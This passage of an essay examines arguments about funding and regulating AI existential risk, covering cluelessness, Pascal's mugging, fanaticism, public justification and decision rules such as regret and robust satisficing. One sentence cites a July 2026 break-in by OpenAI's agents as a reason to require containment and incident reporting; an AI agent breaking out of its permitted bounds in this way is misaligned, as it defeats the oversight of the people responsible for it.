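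Opponents of regulation face the same difficulty. Ball fears that early rules will lock in mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably raise the risk. But leaving AI companies alone also affects the far future in ways that are mostly unforeseeable. A legislator who thinks deep ignorance about the future rules out confidence that limits on open models would help cannot consistently be confident that they would do harm.

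This reply answers selective doubt, but it doesn't show that AI risk should come first. If nobody can compare the long-run effects of different actions, there is no basis for calling AI safety, or any other cause, the best use of money. Anyone who still ranks AI risk first has to show that some AI safety projects have less ambiguous long-run effects than the alternatives.

Other philosophers have defended consequentialism itself. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. We may be unable to prove that tables exist, but few people conclude that they don't. Likewise, an act's consequences may determine whether it is right even if we can't know them. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, similarly argues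 that what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably find out how to promote it. Both points may save utilitarianism as a theory of what makes acts right, but they don't help a donor decide whether to fund the company. The essay adds that hidden high stakes leave ordinary judgements of expected value intact. That answers simple cluelessness, where the unknown effects are symmetrical, but in complex cases those ordinary judgements are themselves in doubt.

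A government might try to avoid the problem by considering only its own citizens over the next thirty years. That would remove the doubts about population in the distant future, and with them most of Mogensen's argument. The government would still not know whether a safety-minded company makes AI safer, because any race between companies would take place within those thirty years. But people can gather evidence over that period by checking whether rivals adopt the company's safety methods and whether the industry spends more or less time testing models after the company enters the market. If rivals adopted the methods and tests became longer, the donor could reasonably raise the bottom of her range above 50%.

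## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

A donor who is sure that her $100 will lower the risk of an AI catastrophe must still decide whether a reduction of one in a trillion is worth the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it does far more good than spending the $100 on malaria nets, because so many future lives are at stake. Many people feel that it is a mistake to base the decision on so small a chance. A *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson reports that Greaves and MacAskill themselves count this among the strongest objections to strong longtermism.

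### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The wager of the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal works because an infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, while believers give up only finite goods on earth. A common reply is that some other god might reward doubters and punish believers, so both belief and doubt could bring infinite rewards.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaced the infinite stakes with finite ones. Yudkowsky had named the problem in a blog post two years earlier. In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps one in 1,000 and refuses. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times what the wallet holds, and Pascal answers that he is much less likely to see 20,000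 livres than 100. This is a good answer, because if a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is giving a single probability for promises of every size. Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, which are worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days in expectation. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

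### A thousand good trades

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability *ε* above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, however large, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance *ε* of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

Someone who maximises expected value prefers a probability *ε* of getting *V* to the certainty of getting *v* whenever *V* is larger than *v* ÷ *ε*. She would give up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10¹⁵. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value must be a fanatic, because she sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. Wilkinson points out that most rival theories of value, including those that give priority to the worst off, lead to the same result when combined with expected value maximisation.

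People can also arrive at fanaticism without multiplying anything. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her a series of trades. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years but is slightly less likely to work. In their version each trade lowers the chance by 0.1% of its previous value, and after 50,000 trades it is below one in 10²¹. If each trade costs 1%, a thousand are enough:

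| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |

Every trade looks like a bargain, yet someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

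- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. She takes all the trades.
- **Timidity.** At some point she refuses a very slightly lower chance, however much larger the prize.
- **Non-transitivity.** She thinks each ticket better than the one before it but doesn't think the last better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about the third option. Its best-known drawback is that a person who prefers each ticket to the one before it, and the first ticket to the last, would pay a small fee for every swap and end up with the ticket she started with.

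Timidity requires rejecting apparent improvements, though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. The organisers change it so that a win nearly always saves 10,000, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That is surely an improvement. They change it again, so that a win usually saves 100,000 and one in a hundred saves 998. After a thousand such changes, a win usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people and one win in a hundred saves nobody. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who would not accept that drop for any prize, however large, has to reject at least one of the changes, although each multiplies the usual number saved by ten and at worst saves one person fewer.

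### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and tests it on a hard case. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets and, he stipulates, certainly save one life. Or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, that her donation would allow infinitely many blissful lives. He intuitively favours the nets, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

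His main arguments do not assume expected value theory. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a related argument that needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001. A distant planet that you can't affect has between zero and a million happy people. The chance of zero is one in a million, every other number is very slightly less likely, and your gamble succeeds only if the planet is empty.

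Whichever you choose, the total number of happy people on both planets will be between 1 and 1,000,001. If you choose the certain life, the lowest total is slightly more likely than any other, and if you gamble, the highest total is. Nothing else differs, so the gamble is better for the universe as a whole. If people you can't affect are irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better when you leave them out. The same argument works for any probability, however small, so fanaticism follows.

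Wilkinson's version concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists still know little about. He shows that with enough uncertainty about how good life was there, even an opponent of fanaticism has to prefer the risky option. Yet she knows she would stop preferring it once archaeologists settled the question, whatever they found. He thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

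Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics can't keep the principles behind these arguments either. In one game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, then creates two happy lives if that took one flip, four if it took two, eight if three, and so on. A worse game has the same odds but creates one life fewer each time (one, three, seven, and so on). If distant events are irrelevant, playing the better game on two planets must be better than playing the worse game on both.

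Russell then links the two copies of the worse game with an extra coin. If it lands heads, the first planet gets one life, and the second gets one fewer than twice what the better game would have created. If it lands tails, the planets swap. Each planet still has a one-half chance of one life, a one-quarter chance of three and so on. But together they always get twice what the better game creates, which is what they would get if both planets played the better game with the same flips, so the supposedly better pair of games is no better. A fanatic can restrict the principle that distant events are irrelevant to gambles with a limited number of outcomes, which is all that Kosonen's example requires, but Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to believe the restricted principle and not the general one.

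The coin game also turns Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument against him. However many lives a round produced, a fanatic would trade them for a new round. So she knows before seeing the result that she will prefer a new round, whatever the result is. Russell proves that fanaticism is inconsistent with the principle Wilkinson relied on, provided that better odds of better outcomes are always better. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true.

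Fanatics also face a more practical difficulty. As Beckstead and Thomas show, someone who prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any certain good must also prefer a tiny chance of an infinite prize. This leads back to Pascal's original wager, and a consistent fanatic has no obvious reason to stop at AI safety. Suppose AI safety protects 10²⁴ future lives and positronium research offers one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of infinitely many. The fanatic should then fund the positronium research, unless protecting humanity from AI is itself the best way to reach an infinite future. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, examines a case in which expected value theory cannot rank any of our options.

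### Three ways out and what they cost

The simplest response is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends treating them as zero, whatever the stakes. But suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a lottery has ten million tickets, each of which gives its holder a different number of extra years of life, always at least ten. Each result has a one-in-ten-million chance, so someone who followed the rule would ignore them all and think a ticket worthless, although it is certain to add at least ten years to her life.

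Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst results of a gamble, except to break ties. This deals with the lottery, but the value of a gamble still changes abruptly at the threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one good life. People who follow the rule also still accept wild gambles whose odds are slightly better than the threshold.

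Ignoring small probabilities also makes the value of AI safety spending depend on how many people give the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000. If a single foundation gives the whole sum, its effect is above a threshold of one in a million and counts in full. If a million people give $1,000 each, the money pays for the same research, but each person lowers the risk by only one in 100 billion and so should regard their own gift as useless. According to a summary of another of her papers, Kosonen defends longtermism even if people discount small probabilities.

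Another escape is to put an upper limit on value. As the number of happy lives grows, each addition counts for less, and the total never passes the limit. This blocks fanaticism but is a departure from total utilitarianism, and it produces its own odd choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that ten billion years of happy life would take someone almost to the limit, and offer her a coin toss:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
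|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

She picks A. She turns down an even chance of a life 10⁷⁰ times as long to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

The limit also doesn't stop her from favoring long shots. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but historians can't quite rule out forgery. If the records are genuine, the world's value is already near the limit, and even a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. So she may do better to help a few people on the slim chance that the records are false.

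A limit on how much the future can count weakens the argument for AI safety only if the limit is low. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $100 spent on AI safety does more good than $100 spent on malaria nets as long as the whole future can count for more than 25 billion present lives.

The third escape is risk aversion, such as preferring to save ten people for certain over an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Mild aversion of this sort doesn't prevent fanaticism. Aversion that makes each extra life count for less has to be so strong that value again has a limit, which brings back the coin-toss problem. Risk aversion could instead give small probabilities less weight than their actual size. If someone squares each probability, one in a million gets the weight of one in a trillion, but a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a trillion people still beats saving one person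 for certain.

Risk aversion can count for or against spending on AI safety, depending on which risk the donor wants to avoid. A donor averse to bad outcomes for the world should spend more on making extinction less likely than expected value suggests, while one averse to wasting her money should choose something more certain to help, such as malaria nets.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be made better or worse. But he thinks a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions.

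### Total risk and one actor's share of it

Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise. Many forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century between a fraction of a percent and several percent. Kosonen's example of choosing between charities illustrates the difference. One charity saves one person for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor who picks the second will probably save nobody, but few people would call her a fanatic. They might call her one if she picked a charity with one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people, although both gambles save ten lives in expectation.

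Nobody can buy the removal of the whole risk, however. What a donor or a legislature gets for its trouble is a change in the risk, which may be far smaller. The first two rows below use Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, and the third assumes an unusually effective law:

| Who acts | Fall in the chance of extinction | Lives saved in expectation among people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| A donor who gives $100 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0083 |
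| A foundation that gives $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| A legislature that halves a 1% risk | 1 in 200 | 41.5 million |

The legislature's choice has little in common with Pascal's, and the same is true for a much weaker law. Suppose a law costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Among the 340 million people in the United States alone, it would save an expected 34,000 lives, at about $294,000 each. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so if they believed the estimate of the law's effect, they could approve it without considering future generations.

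The small donor's case is closer to Pascal's. On the cautious figures, her $100 would save fewer living people than if she spent it on bed nets, so her choice depends on multiplying a one-in-a-trillion chance by the size of the future. Russell calculates from one of Bostrom's estimates that lowering existential risk by about one in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 people directly. Someone who acted on that would let 100,000 people die in order to do something that would almost certainly make no difference.

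### Voting and seat belts

Advocates of work on existential risk often compare it to voting. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this comparison and adds that nobody regards voting as a case of Pascal's mugging. Suppose a voter has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would leave each of 300 million citizens $100 better off. Her vote is worth $3,000 to the country in expectation, which makes it worth an hour of queuing.

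Similarly, if a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a driver's life on any one trip, she can expect to get home safely without it, but over a billion trips belts save about a hundred drivers. Francis's *Summary*, an account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, gives a case on the other side, in which a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but it would be unreasonable to run out of toilet paper for fear of it. People sensibly weigh small risks against what they would have to give up to avoid them.

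Both comparisons show that a chance is not negligible merely because one person's share of it is tiny. But an electorate as a whole is certain to choose the winner, while the whole $1 billion spent on AI safety has only a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe on the cautious figures, or one in 2,000 if the risk is 5%. The comparison with voting holds only if the combined effort of everyone involved has a fair chance of changing the result. That is plausible for AI safety research and regulation taken together if the total risk is several percent and much of it is avoidable, but much less plausible if the risk is one in a million.

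Unlike donors to AI safety, the drivers are also taking separate risks, so luck evens out across their trips and statisticians can count the survivors. Monton argues that a person lives only once, and too briefly for very long odds to even out. Wilkinson answers that in moral matters we should count everyone's choices, not just one person's, and that over enough of them even fanatical gambles turn out well. This answer works for seat belts and malaria nets but works badly for extinction, because a million donors to the same research are all betting on whether it prevents a single catastrophe, so they all win or lose together. That is no reason to ignore the risk, but the donors can't expect their luck to even out in the long run.

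Drivers also know that seat belts help more often than they harm. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a case where such knowledge is missing. A mugger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting humanity's future. They may, but keeping the money might affect it just as much, so this is a case of simple cluelessness. Donors to AI safety need better evidence than the mugger offers.

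### When the charge is fair

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager is fair when an advocate reasons that the risk can't be exactly zero, calls it one in a billion, and multiplies by 10²⁴ lives. The mugger got Pascal's wallet the same way. He turned "you can't rule it out" into a number, then chose a prize large enough to justify handing over the wallet. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. An advocate who makes this kind of calculation should do the same.

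The comparison is unfair to someone who thinks the risk is 1% or more and has reasons for it, however weak. Her probability may be wrong, but it isn't tiny, and she would take the risk just as seriously if the world were certain to end in 2200 for some other reason. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate objection, that nobody knows the probability.

A legislator who suspects that the argument for a law is a Pascal's mugging can recalculate the law's benefits without counting anyone born after this century. If the law still saves enough people to justify its cost, its supporters don't need to appeal to the far future, and calling their argument a Pascal's wager doesn't answer it. If the law is justified only when she includes the trillions of later lives, its supporters are asking her to accept fanaticism or something close to it.

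## How governments can decide when the probabilities are disputed

Even a legislator who considers only people alive today needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is, and careful forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor think she has no right to restrict anyone on the basis of these estimates until someone can justify them.

### Laws that reasonable people could reject

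Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A state may limit people's freedom only on grounds that it can explain to them and that they could not reasonably reject.
2. Reasonable people can reject every existing estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.
3. So a state may not limit people's freedom on the strength of those estimates.

Governments need to explain the probabilities behind their laws, because people can't opt out of a law the way they can decline a bookmaker's odds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens and some people bear much more of them than others.

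The argument rules out certain reasons for a law but allows the same law to be passed for other reasons. For example, a legislature could limit open models because criminals were using them to write malware, which would not require any estimate of the risk of extinction. The argument also doesn't apply to research grants, unless taxing people to pay for research counts as limiting their freedom.

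The second premise is true of any particular figure. A reasonable person can reject the claim that the chance of extinction is 10%, but she would find it harder to reject the claim that it is more than one in a million. Some policies can be justified by a claim of that second kind alone. Shulman and Thornley say in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that estimates of catastrophic risks need not be very accurate, because it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value.

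The first premise should also apply to other dangers, such as nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the yearly chance of a crisis like the Cuban one leading to war between the United States and Russia is between 0.02% and 0.5%. Researchers also disagree about whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world. Yet hardly anyone thinks a state oversteps its authority when it forbids private citizens to enrich uranium. The case for the ban doesn't depend on these estimates, because everyone knows that one bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima.

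Climate policy relies heavily on disputed numbers. Under President Biden, the US government used an estimate of the harm done by carbon dioxide to decide how strictly to regulate power stations and cars. That estimate depends on whether harm to foreigners counts, and on how much to discount the future. American agencies have used discount rates from 2% to 7%. At 2%, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $14 today, and at 7% as about 12 cents. Reasonable people reject each of these rates, but governments still regulate emissions. They can at least explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet and confirm the warming with temperature measurements.

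In the Covid pandemic, governments closed schools and businesses while the death rate was still uncertain. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, recalls that he and two colleagues used an early estimate of 0.44%, and he now puts the rate at around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back their activity, and he sees little sign that this was the right amount. Many citizens rejected the restrictions even though the virus was already known to be deadly.

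So the first premise can't require agreement on the probabilities, or it would forbid much of what governments do about these dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor could adopt a weaker version, in which a state may act on disputed probabilities if it can point to a danger that people can check for themselves. Part of the danger from AI now meets that standard. Anyone can read about the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which is a good public reason to make companies contain their agents and report such incidents. Inferring a risk of human extinction from that incident still depends on personal judgement. Under the weaker version, a government could therefore defend inspections and reporting duties fairly easily but would struggle to defend a moratorium.

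The argument also treats only regulation as needing justification. But leaving AI companies alone needs it too, because it lets them expose people to a danger those people never agreed to. An official who defends this by calling the risk negligible is relying on an estimate that those people can reasonably reject. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that commentators who played down catastrophic AI risk before that year's British AI summit overlooked a simple principle of risk management: the bigger the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Most of these commentators thought people should worry about AI's short-term risks instead, but the paper questions whether people have to choose between the two.

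A defender of the liberal principle can answer that a state has to justify coercion in a way that it doesn't have to justify every failure to prevent harm. Police who jail an innocent man do something worse than police who fail to catch a burglar. The answer is less convincing when the state permits one party to endanger others. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and the regulator doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. But a drug company can run a trial, and nobody has a test that would show an AI system could never cause a catastrophe, so the same rule for AI might amount to a ban. The need for public reasons counts against burdensome restrictions, but it doesn't make inaction the right choice by default.

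### The value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley advise people who care about the far future to leave it out when they talk to governments about budgets. They prefer the method American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Economists observe how much extra pay workers demand for riskier jobs, or how much people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their own chance of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million and a low figure of about $7 million.

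Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. This gives a 17% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or 1.85% per decade if the danger is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

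They propose a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. The package includes prototype vaccines, arms control, research on AI safety, and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

- With five billion deaths in a world of nine billion, each American's risk falls by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
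- At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. This still exceeds the cost.

These are cautious choices. If the value of a life is $11.8 million, the discount rate 3% and the fall in risk 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

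The assumed fall in risk is the least certain number here. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge collection of worlds like ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This judgment is an intuition, so critics who distrust intuitions about AI will distrust it too. When only living Americans are counted, the package breaks even if it removes about 4% of the danger Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. If the danger is a tenth of their estimate, the package has to remove about 40% of it, which is much harder to believe.

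Most of the money, however, is for risks other than AI. Pandemic precautions take the largest share, and Shulman and Thornley can defend them even to someone who rejects every published p(doom), because the argument doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the precautions would cost.

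AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, the benefit to living Americans covers this cost if the work lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 52,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.05% per decade. To cover its cost, the research would have to remove about 4% of that decade's risk. So even the more sceptical group's median is high enough to justify the spending, provided the research works moderately well and doesn't make things worse.

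### Why not tell governments about the far future?

Shulman and Thornley give two reasons why a democracy cannot use the longtermist argument. Many citizens reject its main premise, that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify extreme policies. A government that accepted it might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that somebody would be left to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove it.

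Shulman and Thornley also think a government would lose little by ignoring the longtermist argument. The best ways to prevent extinction tend to be good value for people alive today, and each further precaution achieves less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation. The combined risk is 1%. A measure that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point. A second measure that halves the other chance then removes only a quarter of a point, though it would have removed half a point on its own. They claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as following the longtermist argument, but this is a judgement, because they illustrate the pattern without measuring it.

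Shelters for rebuilding civilisation are the main exception, because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists persuade their fellow citizens to support them. If Americans came to care enough to pay $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on shelters. In one survey, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that some people survive. That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. This role for longtermism fits the principle of public justification well, since the government acts on a concern its citizens actually have.

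### How much safety to buy

Jones reaches a far larger figure than Shulman and Thornley, also without counting future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than America's annual GDP per person (about $85,000). His model assumes a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade.

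He then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. With the other assumptions at their starting values, spending nothing is best if the risk over the decade is below roughly 0.25%, a threshold several times the superforecasters' estimate of the risk.

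The same low forecast can justify spending $10 billion in one calculation and nothing in the other because the two make different assumptions about what the money achieves. Jones initially assumes that $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that it would remove about 5%. Neither figure comes from data on AI safety work. A government deciding how much to spend could learn as much from finding out which safety research works as from better forecasts of extinction.

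### Growth in exchange for risk

Advanced AI might also make people much richer, and a government that stops it would give up that gain. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks how much danger people should accept for faster growth. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes one case in which AI makes people about 50 times richer over 40 years but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, or about a one-in-three chance over the whole period. In a common economic model of preferences, people would accept this risk.

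The acceptable risk of death depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. For example, someone might consume 100 times the bare minimum for survival, with a life at that minimum counted as worth nothing. If every doubling of her consumption adds the same amount to her wellbeing (log utility, or a risk aversion of 1), she would accept up to a 46% chance of death in return for fifty times as much consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, the gains shrink faster, and she already has 99% of the wellbeing that any amount of money could give her. She would then accept at most a 1% chance of death, even for unlimited wealth.

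People don't tire of longer lives in the same way. Jones found that accepting a relatively large risk could be worthwhile if AI cured enough diseases, because a cautious person would be exchanging one chance of death for another.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for all humanity and must choose whether to build AI that can do every job. If it takes over and shares human goals, the economy grows by 30% a year. If it doesn't share them, everyone dies at once. Without it, growth continues at 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner should build it only if the chance of extinction is below these limits:

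| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, in line with most studies of individual behavior. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% exceeds the resulting limit, although their forecast includes futures in which nobody builds such a system. But lowering risk aversion to 1 raises the limit about 160-fold, so a planner who knew the exact chance of extinction could still not know what to do. The studies also measure how people treat risks to themselves, and Growiec and Prettner warn that people may feel differently about a risk to the whole species.

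The planner can only build the system or give it up for good. With a risk aversion of 1, this has the odd effect that a planner who cares more about the future accepts more danger. The highest acceptable risk rises from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 69% at 1%, because giving up the system deprives every later generation of the extra wealth. A planner who could wait twenty years for better safety methods would lose much less. Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed assumed that people could wait.

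Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much making the system safe would be worth. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is more plausible than it sounds because, at 30% growth, the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption within about eight years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. However, their figure is the value of removing the danger completely, which nobody knows how to do at any price.

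### Different rules for the same choice

A legislature may have to choose before anyone settles these questions. Suppose it is considering three options for the most advanced AI: no rule, a duty to report tests and accidents, or a moratorium. Without intervention, AI would turn out well in a low-risk world but do enormous damage in a high-risk one. The points for each outcome below are invented. The next three columns give each option's expected value if the chance of being in the high-risk world is 0.38%, 3% or 12%. These are the superforecasters' median, the experts' median and the experts' upper quartile for the probability of extinction.

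| Option | Low-risk world | High-risk world | Expected value at 0.38% | At 3% | At 12% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −400 | 98.1 | 85.0 | 40.0 | 300 |
| Reporting duties | 95 | −150 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 65.6 | 50 |
| Moratorium | 20 | −100 | 19.5 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 80 |

**Expected value** favours no rule if the chance is below about 2%, reporting duties if it is between about 2% and 60%, and the moratorium if it is above 60%. It therefore favours no rule at 0.38% and reporting duties at both 3% and 12%. Legislators who disagree about whether the chance is 3% or 12% can still agree on the policy, but those who think it is 1% would favour no rule.

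The points matter as much as the probabilities. A total utilitarian who counts all the people who might never be born would put much larger losses in the high-risk column. If each loss were a million times greater, the moratorium would have the highest expected value whenever the chance was above about 1.5 in a million. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept this result.

Choosing the option with the **best worst case** requires no probabilities. The worst results are −400, −150 and −100, so a legislature that follows this rule chooses the moratorium. It would do so even if the high-risk world had one chance in a billion and the moratorium were only one point better there. The legislature also has to be sure what the worst case is. If a moratorium at home let a less careful country take the lead, the moratorium's worst result might be −200, and the same rule would favour reporting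 duties.

**Regret** is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same world. In the high-risk world, the legislature does 300 points worse with no rule than it would with a moratorium. In the low-risk world, a moratorium has a regret of 80 points. Reporting duties have a regret of five points in the low-risk world and 50 in the high-risk one. This decision rule selects reporting duties because their largest regret, 50 points, is the smallest of the three.

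Regret is useful for justifying a policy to the public because it measures how strong a complaint each side could make. A citizen who is certain that AI is safe loses 5 points under reporting duties and 80 under a moratorium, so it is much easier to ask her to accept the reporting duties.

But adding an option that nobody wants can change which policy the rule selects. Suppose a legislator proposes seizing every large data centre, which scores −300 in the low-risk world and 50 in the high-risk one. The best result in the high-risk world is now 50 instead of −100, so the largest regret rises to 200 for reporting duties and to 150 for the moratorium. Seizure loses, with a largest regret of 400, but adding it switches the choice from reporting duties to the moratorium. A campaigner for the moratorium could therefore win by proposing a more extreme policy.

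### Looking for policies that hold up

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, illustrates it with the design of a flood wall. The engineers simulate each design in a wide range of plausible futures. They compare the designs by regret, or by how often the city floods, and identify the futures in which each one fails. The results may suggest a new kind of wall or show that some futures need closer study, so the engineers repeat the analysis until they understand the trade-offs.

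The main advantage of this approach over picking a rule and applying it once is that it searches for new options. In the AI example, reporting duties do worst when the reports reveal a danger and nobody can act on it. The legislature might therefore add a power to halt training if the reports show certain warning signs. Suppose this version scores 92 in the low-risk world and −110 in the high-risk one. Its largest regret is only ten points, and if the high-risk world has a 12% chance, it has a higher expected value than reporting duties alone. The legislators would have improved the law without agreeing on a probability, provided the warning signs appear in time.

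Governments still need a way to decide when a policy is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be satisfactory, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the legislature wants an expected value of at least 60 points. Having no rule achieves this as long as the chance of the high-risk world is at most 8%. Reporting duties achieve it up to about 14%, and a moratorium never does, so the legislature should choose reporting duties. If it only wants to avoid anything worse than −100, it should choose the moratorium, which meets that standard at every probability. If it insists on at least 98 points, only having no rule can achieve that. The legislature has to decide how much it is willing to lose before the method can help.

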